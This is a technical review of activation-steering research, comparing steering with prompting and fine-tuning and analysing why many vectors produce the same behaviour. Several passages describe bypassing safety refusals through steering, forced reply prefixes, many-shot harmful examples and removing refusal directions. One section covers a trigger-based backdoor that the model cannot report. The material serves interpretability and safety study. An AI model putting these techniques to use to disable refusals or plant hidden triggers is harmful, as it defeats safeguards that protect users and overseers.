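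The formula for preference can take many shapes. With α₀ = b = c = 0, a = 1 and L = 25, it gives:

| Strength α | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference with k = 0.5 | 0.98 | 3.54 | 4.47 | 4.85 |
| Preference with k = 1 | 0.96 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

The upper curve levels off and the lower one rises and falls. For difference-in-means vectors, Xu and colleagues report that the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the data it was fitted to. Such close fits are weak support for the manifold, because a formula with nine adjustable numbers should fit most smooth curves of this kind.

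Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test, using curves fitted to training examples to predict test examples. The utility curves for difference-in-means vectors explained at least 97% of the variation in five of six cases and 37% in the other. The preference curves explained between 75% and 99% in five cases, but in the sixth, psychopathy in Gemma, the curve did worse than predicting the average.

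Xu and colleagues did not measure how far the steered activations were from the manifold. They infer the loss of validity from the same curves it is meant to explain. The levelling off also has a simpler explanation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the final normalization makes the logits approach fixed values under very strong steering, so preference and utility must both flatten whether or not there is a manifold.

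Some of the damage also occurs because adding a large steering vector makes different activations point in similar directions. Suppose two tokens have activations of length 10 that are orthogonal to each other and to the steering vector. Adding a steering vector of length 10 to both gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5, which rises to 0.8 for a vector of length 20 and 0.96 for one of length 50. Normalization removes differences in length, so later layers receive nearly the same input for both tokens and have little information to distinguish them.

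Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method called SPLIT, which raises preference while keeping both answers in each pair likely. On the AXBENCH concepts in Gemma, SPLIT's steering vectors had a combined score of 1.65 out of 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.56 for the best competing vector. In Qwen the scores were 1.65 and 1.64. These results support training for utility as well as preference, but they don't test the manifold explanation, because SPLIT uses only the probabilities of the answers and doesn't measure distance from ordinary activations.

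## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Examples in a prompt can also make a model's behaviour switch abruptly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that examples and steering vectors both change the probability the model assigns to a concept, such as a particular persona.

### Adding to the log-odds of a concept

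In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule. For a concept c and a prompt x,

log [P(c|x) / P(not c|x)] = log [P(c) / P(not c)] + log [P(x|c) / P(x|not c)].

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before the model has processed any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. Earlier studies found that a language model learns less from each further example, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, N. If the nth example adds An⁻ˢ, with s between 0 and 1, then N examples add about AN¹⁻ˢ/(1 − s), which can be written as γN^q, where q = 1 − s and γ is a constant.

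For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume the linear representation hypothesis, so the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h plus a constant. Adding αv then changes the log-odds by α(w·v), whatever the prompt. With *a* for w·v and *b* for the prior log-odds, the full formula is

log-odds = aα + b + γN^q.

The probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the log-odds rise.

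Suppose a concept starts with a probability of 2% and each unit of steering strength adds 1.5 to its log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The starting log-odds are log(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.

| Steering strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.89 | −2.39 | −0.89 | 0.61 | 2.11 | 3.61 |
| Probability | 2% | 8% | 29% | 65% | 89% | 97% |

More than half of the total rise comes between strengths 2 and 4.

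Examples can replace steering in this formula. If γ = 1 and q = 0.5, nine examples add 3 to the log-odds, as much as steering at strength α = 2. Without steering, the concept becomes more likely than not after about 15 examples. This takes 6 examples with α = 1 and 29 with α = −1.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that the model does not normally adopt: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether it would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona. The steering vector was a difference-in-means. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only raised the logit of "Yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other.

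They fitted the formula's four constants to average behaviour and used it to predict the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. The predicted number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not correlated with the observed number at 0.97. Results were similar in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although the correlation for the number of examples was lower in Qwen, at 0.91. The formula also worked for a task with swapped sentiment labels (0.96), but less well for traits that the models already tended to show (0.87).

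These results support the claim that the two effects add together, so steering shifts the learning curve without changing its shape. They are weaker evidence that steering changes a prior belief. Bigelow and colleagues assign the term aα to the prior because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but a fixed piece of extra evidence would change the formula in the same way.

The formula also fails at high strengths. It predicts that the probability approaches 100%, but the actual probability fell back to 50% when the strength passed a limit that varied between personas, even with many examples in the prompt. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

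### Log-odds or basins

If the belief account is right, the log-odds change steadily with steering strength and only the probability changes abruptly. The basin account of Finlayson and colleagues suggests that the log-odds should stay nearly flat while the activation remains in one basin, jump when it crosses into another, and level off again.

We can't settle this from average behaviour, because averaging hides jumps that happen at different steering strengths. The behaviour could jump from 0% to 100% on every prompt, at a strength that varies between prompts. If those strengths follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one), the average is exactly the sigmoid that the belief account predicts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, and they note that it describes averages better than individual responses.

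An experiment to distinguish the two accounts has to test each prompt separately. A researcher would steer at an early layer, so that many later layers can sharpen the response, then raise the strength in small steps and record the log-odds between two answers. Under the belief account, the log-odds change linearly with strength. With the numbers in the example, moving the probability of an answer from 10% to 90% changes the log-odds by 4.4, which takes 2.9 units of strength. If most prompts switched within half a unit, at different strengths, the belief account would be wrong about individual prompts even though it fits their average.

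Adding examples to the prompt would be a second test. Under the belief account, examples raise the whole line without changing its slope. Under the basin account, they may bring the activation closer to the boundary, so that a jump still occurs, but earlier. For each prompt, the jump should also occur where the later layers stretch activation space most, and Finlayson and colleagues already have a way to measure that stretching.

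Their language experiment does not distinguish between the accounts, because the belief account also predicts that tokens with different starting log-odds need different pushes. The predictions differ more when the push is too strong. In the formula, a stronger push never makes the concept less likely, whereas an activation can overshoot a basin. The fall to 50% at high strengths could be such an overshoot or general damage to the model.

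### Vectors that carry a task

The belief account treats the effect of many examples as a single number. Two studies from 2023 found that a single vector can carry much of what a model learns from examples, even when the model must compute a different answer for each input.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They extracted the task in two steps:

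1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated input, such as "Plum →", and store the activation of the last arrow at a middle layer.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's activation at that layer with the stored one.

The second prompt contains no examples, so any knowledge of the task must come from the stored vector. Across 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, models given the vector reached about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector, they reached only 10–20% of that accuracy. The models were LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

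The vector can also override examples. When the prompt showed verbs in the past tense but the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, LLaMA gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In the other two conflicts that Hendel and colleagues tested, its answers matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. These results show that the model relies heavily on the vector. They don't show that vectors and examples add up, as the belief account requires, because the procedure replaces the activation instead of adding to it. The results are also limited to tasks with one-token answers.

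Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, add the vector, which makes their method closer to ordinary steering. They build it from the attention heads that carry the task. As *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) explains, the search for these heads uses prompts with shuffled answers, from which the model cannot infer the task. Patching in a head's average output from correct prompts shows how much that head raises the probability of the right answer. The function vector for a task is

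v = Σ (average output of head j on that task), summed over the top-ranked heads.

Adding the function vector to the last token of a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. This also works when the prompt is ordinary prose, and the effect is strongest in the middle layers. Function vectors often contain information about the set of possible answers, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone could not reproduce the vectors' effect. Adding the vectors for two tasks can, to some extent, produce a vector for a more complex task.

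A fixed vector can produce different answers because the later layers combine it with the input. For example, the vector for "capital city" leads to "Paris" after "France" and to "Madrid" after "Spain". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that such a vector forms as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

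### Steering only the start of a reply

A prompt affects a reply only through the tokens that come before it, whereas most steering methods add the vector to every new token. Prefix steering adds it only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next few. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask when prefix steering can have the same effect as a longer prompt.

They start with a single attention head. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value (1, 0), and a new prompt token would have weight 3 and value (0, 1), where the weights are not yet divided by their sum. Together, the two tokens contribute a total weight of 4 and a weighted value of

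1 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 1) = (1, 3).

If we leave out the new token and steer the existing one to have weight 4 and value (0.25, 0.75), its weighted value is also (1, 3), so the head's output is the same as with the longer prompt. To set weight and value separately, the steering vector needs a component that changes the attention score but that the value matrix maps to zero.

This match holds for one head with everything else fixed. The required vector also depends on the attending token. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to that token's distance from the set of tokens for which the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, errors grew with this distance and tended to grow when steering replaced a longer prompt or was applied to more tokens. It follows that steering can imitate part of what a prompt does, but not that a given steering vector is equivalent to any prompt.

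Their behavioural experiments used difference-in-means directions in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to the models' other abilities, although steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the answer without a box.

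In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse, much as in Finlayson and colleagues' refusal experiment. The opening word could explain the rest of that reply. An early change in wording is a less obvious explanation for the formatting tasks, where the effect appears only after the model has finished its reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether steering changes a lasting, belief-like state or the generated text carries the effect forward.

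One could test whether the text alone sustains the effect by stopping the steered model after a few sentences, deleting its stored keys and values, and having the unsteered model reread the text and continue. If the continuation kept the steered formatting, the text would be enough. If the formatting disappeared, the effect must have depended on information in the steered activations that the text did not contain.

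### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activation as steering. They argue against treating steering and prompting as equivalent.

The proof compares a steered activation with the activation from some other prompt. The squared distance between them is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. The argument extends to all prompts at once because prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the chance that any event in such a list occurs is zero if each has probability zero. The result covers difference-in-means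 vectors and models trained from random initial weights. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

An exact match is a very strict standard, however. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as one likes. The proof also applies to a steering strength of one billionth, which would not visibly change the model's behaviour. It therefore does not establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt can produce, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Even with a huge number of possible prompts, all the activations they produce could be far from the steered one, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

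Their experiments give some evidence of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. On three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it recovered prompts exactly from ordinary activations, but found no match for steered ones even at the first token. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. But this search covers only prompts as long as the original, and a prompt that changes a model's behaviour usually adds text.

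They therefore also tried longer prompts with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing. But these prompts left its activations further from the steered activations than the original prompt did, and the distance grew with the number of examples.

Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief account, but that account only requires steering and examples to have the same effect on the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds depend only on the first of an activation's three coordinates. The unsteered activation is (0, 0, 0), steering moves it to (3, 0, 0), and examples move it to (3, 5, −4). Both change the log-odds equally, but the steered activation is 6.4 from the one with examples and only 3 from the unsteered one. A long prompt changes many things besides the concept, so comparing the activations along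 the steering direction would be more informative than measuring the total distance between them.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a model vulnerable to steering isn't necessarily vulnerable to prompting. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to start its reply with "Here" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. In a version trained to withstand changes to its activations, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still worked in 91% of cases. Other text-based attacks might have worked on that version.

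### Fine-tuning that adds a vector

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the result can be almost the same as adding a vector. The common method LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation") shows why. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it. In the simplest version, with rank 1, the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + (r·x)u,

where training determines the vectors *r* and *u*. The correction always points along *u*, and r·x sets its size and sign. If r·x is about the same for every token, the fine-tuned model is the original one with a constant steering vector. A correction of rank 64 can use up to 64 directions.

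In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning that generalizes in surprising ways. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options without labelling that option as risky. Afterwards, the model described itself as risk-seeking. In another task, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and could then name the real city that the label stood for.

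Researchers trained a rank-64 correction in the MLP of a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between these vectors were almost always close to 1 or −1, so the correction used essentially one of its 64 directions. Cosine similarity does not measure how much the correction added at each token, so the amount may have varied.

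Wang and colleagues extracted this direction and added it to the original model as a constant vector. This also produced the surprising generalization, but less reliably and less strongly than LoRA. Vectors they trained directly matched or outperformed LoRA. For the tasks with code names, however, they added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so the condition for applying it came from the researchers rather than from the vector.

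A constant vector can sometimes produce conditional behaviour without such help. In a backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues always added the same vector to the last token, and the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the last token's unsteered queries in every layer, so the vector probably makes the last token attend to the trigger if there is one. Neither the steered model nor the model trained with LoRA could report that it had a backdoor.

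Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to two more behaviours. They trained one model to write insecure code and others to play a game of getting a partner to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about their own behaviour, such as whether their code is secure. The table shows the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

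| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One vector reproduces most of the effect of rank-1 LoRA, which is unsurprising because a rank-1 LoRA can add only one direction, in an amount that varies from token to token. The comparison shows that this variation matters little here. In the word game, both vectors fall short of the larger LoRA by 6 to 15 percentage points.

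The term "self-awareness" may also be an overstatement. A vector that biases a model towards the concept of risk would make it answer "risk" to questions about its preferences, whether or not it has any self-knowledge. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and each produced few correct answers about the other behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for self-awareness.

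### Where constant vectors fall short of LoRA

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test because the model has to write a long solution. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning, all trained with the same reinforcement learning. Each layer gets one vector, which is the same as adding a new bias term. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training and test problems came from the same collection, either GSM8K or the harder MATH.

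| Model | Problems | No training | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
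| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

On GSM8K, the vectors matched full training in the Instruct model and scored 5 to 7 points lower in the other three. On MATH, they beat full training in the smallest general model, possibly because training so few numbers reduces overfitting. LoRA beat the vectors by 2 to 6 points in all six comparisons outside the Instruct model.

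Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning skills that the original model already has. They assume that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, but they did not test this. Training also rewarded a correct answer only if the model put it in a box. A score near 1% without training may therefore partly reflect the wrong format and understate what the model could do, and some of the gain may come from learning the format.

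They attribute the remaining gap to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to each token. This is plausible because Cai and colleagues improved late-layer vectors by letting their strength depend on the token. But LoRA can also add several directions per layer, and this comparison does not separate the two advantages. Testing a rank-1 correction at every layer, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token, would show how much of the gap comes from each.

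## Why many different vectors produce the same behaviour

Very different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a vector that makes a model write code is not necessarily the model's own representation of code. Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors pointed in very different directions, yet they acted through largely the same circuit. If hundreds of unrelated directions produce the same behaviour, most of them are unlikely to be directions that the model itself uses.

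### Eight hundred directions for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. Sinii and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to assume that vectors with low cosine similarity produce different behaviours.

The search started from a vector of length 7 at layer 8, which came from a method that looks for pushes with a large effect on the activations at layer 16. With this vector, the model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a Python class called "Bomb". Without it, the model refused. The researcher then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

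1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and average the resulting layer-16 activations over the tokens of one prompt.
2. Use gradient descent to find a new layer-8 vector that gives nearly the same average.
3. After every gradient step, remove the new vector's components along the original vector and all the vectors found so far.
4. Repeat the search for the next vector.

The residual stream of this model has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search produced 1,558 before their lengths fell towards zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python. Later ones increasingly produced ordinary refusals or plain prose answers that complied with the request. The code vectors also worked on prompts that the search had not used.

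The new vectors were much longer than the original, at about 20 instead of 7. When the researcher scaled some of them down to length 7, the model refused as usual. Averages of several vectors also failed to produce code at first. The model refused with the average of the first 20 vectors, and gave bomb-making instructions with the average of the first three. Averaging orthogonal vectors gives a shorter vector. The average of *n* orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, the model produced code with them too.

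Many vectors may produce the same behaviour because the model stores common concepts redundantly. It has to combine a concept such as code with many other features, so it might store that concept along several directions and use whichever interferes least with the rest. If so, common concepts should have more working vectors than rare ones. An early count, based on how closely the output probabilities matched those of the original vector, seemed to confirm this. But when the researcher read the outputs, he or she also found about 800 vectors that made the model answer as an alien species, and a small model has no obvious reason to need 800 directions for such a rare concept.

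The vectors could also be adversarial, meaning they push activations to places that no ordinary text reaches. They are long, which supports this explanation, although the search did nothing to keep them short. The researcher suggested testing this by having the model write code without steering and checking whether its activations have large components along any of the 800 vectors. If they don't, the model can write code without using those directions.

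Another proposal was that each vector represents a different token common in code, and that the model plans its reply around that token. This would explain why there are hundreds of vectors, but not why their rescaled averages also work.

### Could they all share one direction?

The vectors might instead all contain a small part of one true code direction. Suppose *d* is that direction, with length 1, and e₁, e₂, … are the code vectors scaled to length 1. For any set of orthogonal unit vectors, Bessel's inequality gives

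(e₁·d)² + (e₂·d)² + … ≤ 1.

Each term is a squared cosine similarity, so the vectors have to divide a total of 1 between them. In the discussion of the result, someone suggested that a cosine of 0.3 with *d* might be enough for steering. At most 11 orthogonal vectors can have a cosine that high, because 12 · 0.3² is already 1.08. If 800 vectors all have the same cosine *c*, then

800c² ≤ 1, so c ≤ 1/√800 ≈ 0.035.

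A vector of length 20 then moves the activation by at most 20 · 0.035 ≈ 0.71 along *d*. Scaled to length 7, it moves the activation by at most 0.25, which could explain why the shorter vectors failed. The original vector, at length 7, would need a cosine of 0.10 with *d* to move the activation by 0.71.

A movement of 0.71 is not much more than chance would give. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically has a component of about 0.44 along any given direction, positive or negative. About one in 18 such vectors would move the activation by more than 0.71 in the direction of *d*. If this movement were enough on its own to make the model write code, about 5% of random vectors of length 20 should do so.

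The averages are harder to explain this way. If every vector has a component of 0.71 along *d*, so does their average, however short it is. Adding the average of the first 20 should therefore have made the model write code, but it refused. A shared direction could still play some part if the vectors' other components also matter, for instance by weakening the refusal.

Adding up all 800 vectors would test this more directly. If they share *d* equally and as much as Bessel's inequality allows, their sum points exactly along *d*. A push of length 0.71 in that direction should then be enough to produce code.

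The other possibility is that the layers after the intervention turn different inputs into similar outputs. The search rewards vectors for matching the original at layer 16, so similar activations there are expected on the prompt it used. But when the comparison was repeated with the question "How do I feed the cat?", runs with different code vectors again had high cosine similarities at layer 16, while runs with random vectors were much less similar. The effects of the code vectors therefore seem to converge within eight layers, even on a new prompt.

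Different vectors can produce the same behaviour without sharing a direction if later layers compute a nonlinear function of the activation. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0), later layers compute the score h₁² + h₂², and the model writes code if the score exceeds 300. Adding either (20, 0) or (−20, 0) gives a score of 400, so both vectors make the model write code even though they point in opposite directions.

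| Push | Length | Score | Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 20 | 400 | Yes |
| (0, 20) | 20 | 400 | Yes |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 49 | No |
| Average of the first two, (10, 10) | 14.1 | 200 | No |
| The same average, rescaled to (14.1, 14.1) | 20 | 400 | Yes |

This example reproduces the main findings, including the failure of the short vectors and the success of the rescaled average. It is only an illustration, but gated MLP neurons could compute something close to a square because they multiply two values computed from the same token. Subtracting a code vector could distinguish this explanation from a shared direction, because it should also produce code if the score depends on squares but make code less likely if the vectors work through a component along *d*.

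### Directions that later layers ignore

For small pushes, there is also a general reason why a steering vector cannot be unique. The change in the logits is approximately αJv, where *J* is the Jacobian. If another vector *w* satisfies Jw = 0, then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv,

so *v* and v + w have the same first-order effect. The set of all such *w* is the null space of *J*, and its dimension is *d* minus the rank of *J*, where *d* is now the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

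Two vectors that produce the same behaviour can even be orthogonal. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −2.25) then have the same effect, because the first coordinate of both is 3, but their dot product is 9 − 9 = 0. Bessel's inequality still limits the size of the shared component, however the vectors differ in the null space. If 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20 all had the same effective component, its length could again be at most 0.71.

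*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses the null-space argument to prove that, within the linear approximation, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector. The paper concludes that successful steering cannot show which direction represents a concept.

The proof needs a direction that has no effect on any logit. Such a direction may not exist, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so *J* can have full rank. It is more realistic to assume that many directions have very little effect. Shafran and Geva's measurements support this, although the few directions that mattered changed with the context. Two different steering vectors are equivalent for every prompt only if their difference, *w*, has no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt. If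 only the third coordinate is irrelevant on one prompt and only the second is irrelevant on another, no such *w* exists.

The argument also fails when *w* is long, even if the later layers do not read it, because normalization then shrinks the rest of the activation.

### Testing whether extra components matter

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different vectors can produce the same behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. To each steering vector they added a random vector orthogonal to it, then compared the resulting text with text steered by the original vector alone. Automatic classifiers scored each trait, and the difference was measured with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over ten random vectors per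 trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treated differences as negligible.

The random vectors had length 1, which is a very small change. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on a larger Llama, even a push three times as long in a purpose-built direction had only a modest effect. A random push of length 1 should therefore do very little, whether or not it lies in a null space. Heimersheim and Mendel also found plateaus, where much larger random changes can have little effect on a model.

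The effect sizes also compare the two steered texts only with each other. If the original vector had no effect, adding a small random vector to it would have no effect either, and the two vectors would count as equivalent. The test is therefore informative only if the original vector changes the trait relative to unsteered text, and the tables do not report that comparison.

Another of their results makes this omission more serious. For each trait, they compared the mean difference with the PCA direction. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet Cohen's d was only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as a striking example of non-identifiability. But under the linear account, if one vector made the text more positive, a vector pointing mostly the other way would normally make it more negative. A simpler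 explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment score much.

In a further test, Venkatesh and Kurapath used 50 random unit vectors for each trait and model, chosen only to be orthogonal to *v*. The average differences ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Being orthogonal to *v* doesn't make Jw zero, although they describe the test as covering the null space. In Qwen, an orthogonal vector as long as *v* shifted the logits about as much as *v* did, so it clearly affected later layers. They suggest that such changes are incoherent and average out, which may well be true, but then the classifiers fail to detect a real difference in the output and the null space does not explain the result.

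An earlier version of the paper also tested the vectors on other topics and genres, and on prompts about safety. There the differences between the two steered texts ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, all above the later version's threshold for equivalence.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. This covariance shows which directions vary between prompts, but a direction can affect the output without varying. Activations along Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions, for example, stay constant, although changing them would alter the output. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can also reveal at most 200 dimensions, however many the later layers use. Venkatesh and Kurapath found ranks of 57 in Llama and 139 in Qwen and put the null space at 86–94% of activation space, but their own formula would give 99% for Llama,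 which has 4,096 dimensions, and 93% for Qwen, which has 2,048.

A stronger experiment would start with vectors that clearly change a trait relative to unsteered text. Researchers would compute *J* on many prompts, find directions that have little effect on any of them, and add to *v* a component along these directions at least as long as *v* itself. They would also test equally long components along sensitive directions. If only the components along sensitive directions changed the steered behaviour, the result would support the null-space explanation.

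### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They trained each direction to do three things:

- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it should make the model answer harmful ones.
- Removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

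They then extended the method from single directions to cones. A cone contains every vector

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₙ are orthogonal and have length 1. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1). Training tests the basis vectors as well as random vectors from the cone, since combinations of two working directions need not work themselves. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions.

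Later layers could still compute a single refusal score even when a whole cone of vectors causes refusals. Suppose the score is g·h, where *g* has length 1 and the same cosine with each of the cone's five orthogonal basis vectors. By Bessel's inequality, this cosine can be as high as 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. When it is positive, adding any vector from the cone raises the score, so every vector in the cone causes refusals if it is long enough. A cosine of 0.45 is also far more useful for steering than 0.035, the maximum for 800 code vectors.

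The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain with a single score. If the activation is a multiple of *g*, removing one basis vector's component takes away 0.45² ≈ 20% of the score. This would stop refusals only if the remaining 80% fell below the model's threshold. If removing any one of several directions works well, refusal may instead need several signals at once. However, Wollschläger and colleagues removed the directions at every layer, so small reductions in a single score could add up enough to stop refusals.

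Orthogonal directions can also depend on each other. If a later layer copies the component along one direction into a second direction, removing that component in an earlier layer also reduces the component along the second. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction not affect the other across layers. They report several refusal directions that satisfy this condition and conclude that refusal has more than one mechanism.

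That would differ from the null-space case, where many vectors differ only in components that have no effect. It is also compatible with the shared circuits that Cheng and colleagues found, since separate signals can feed into the same later components. But the trained directions may have more similar mechanisms than directions found by an unrestricted search. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector, so training favoured directions that reproduced that vector's effects.

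Vectors that control refusal about equally well can have different side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing a trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with trained directions.

Some behaviours may also have fewer alternative vectors than others. The orthogonal vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematical reasoning all did worse than the original.

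### Taking a steering vector apart

If a steering vector mixes the model's own features with irrelevant components, one could try to break it down into those features. Sparse autoencoders seem suited to this, since they describe an activation *a* as a sum of directions with non-negative amounts:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc) and a ≈ W_dec f + b_dec.

Here *f* lists how active each feature is, the columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and σ sets negative values to zero. Earlier attempts to decompose steering vectors this way had mixed results. Some of the features seemed unrelated to the behaviour, and vectors rebuilt from the features often steered worse than the originals.

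In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They gave a sparse autoencoder this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros. The table shows four features that were among the five most active for both.

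| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

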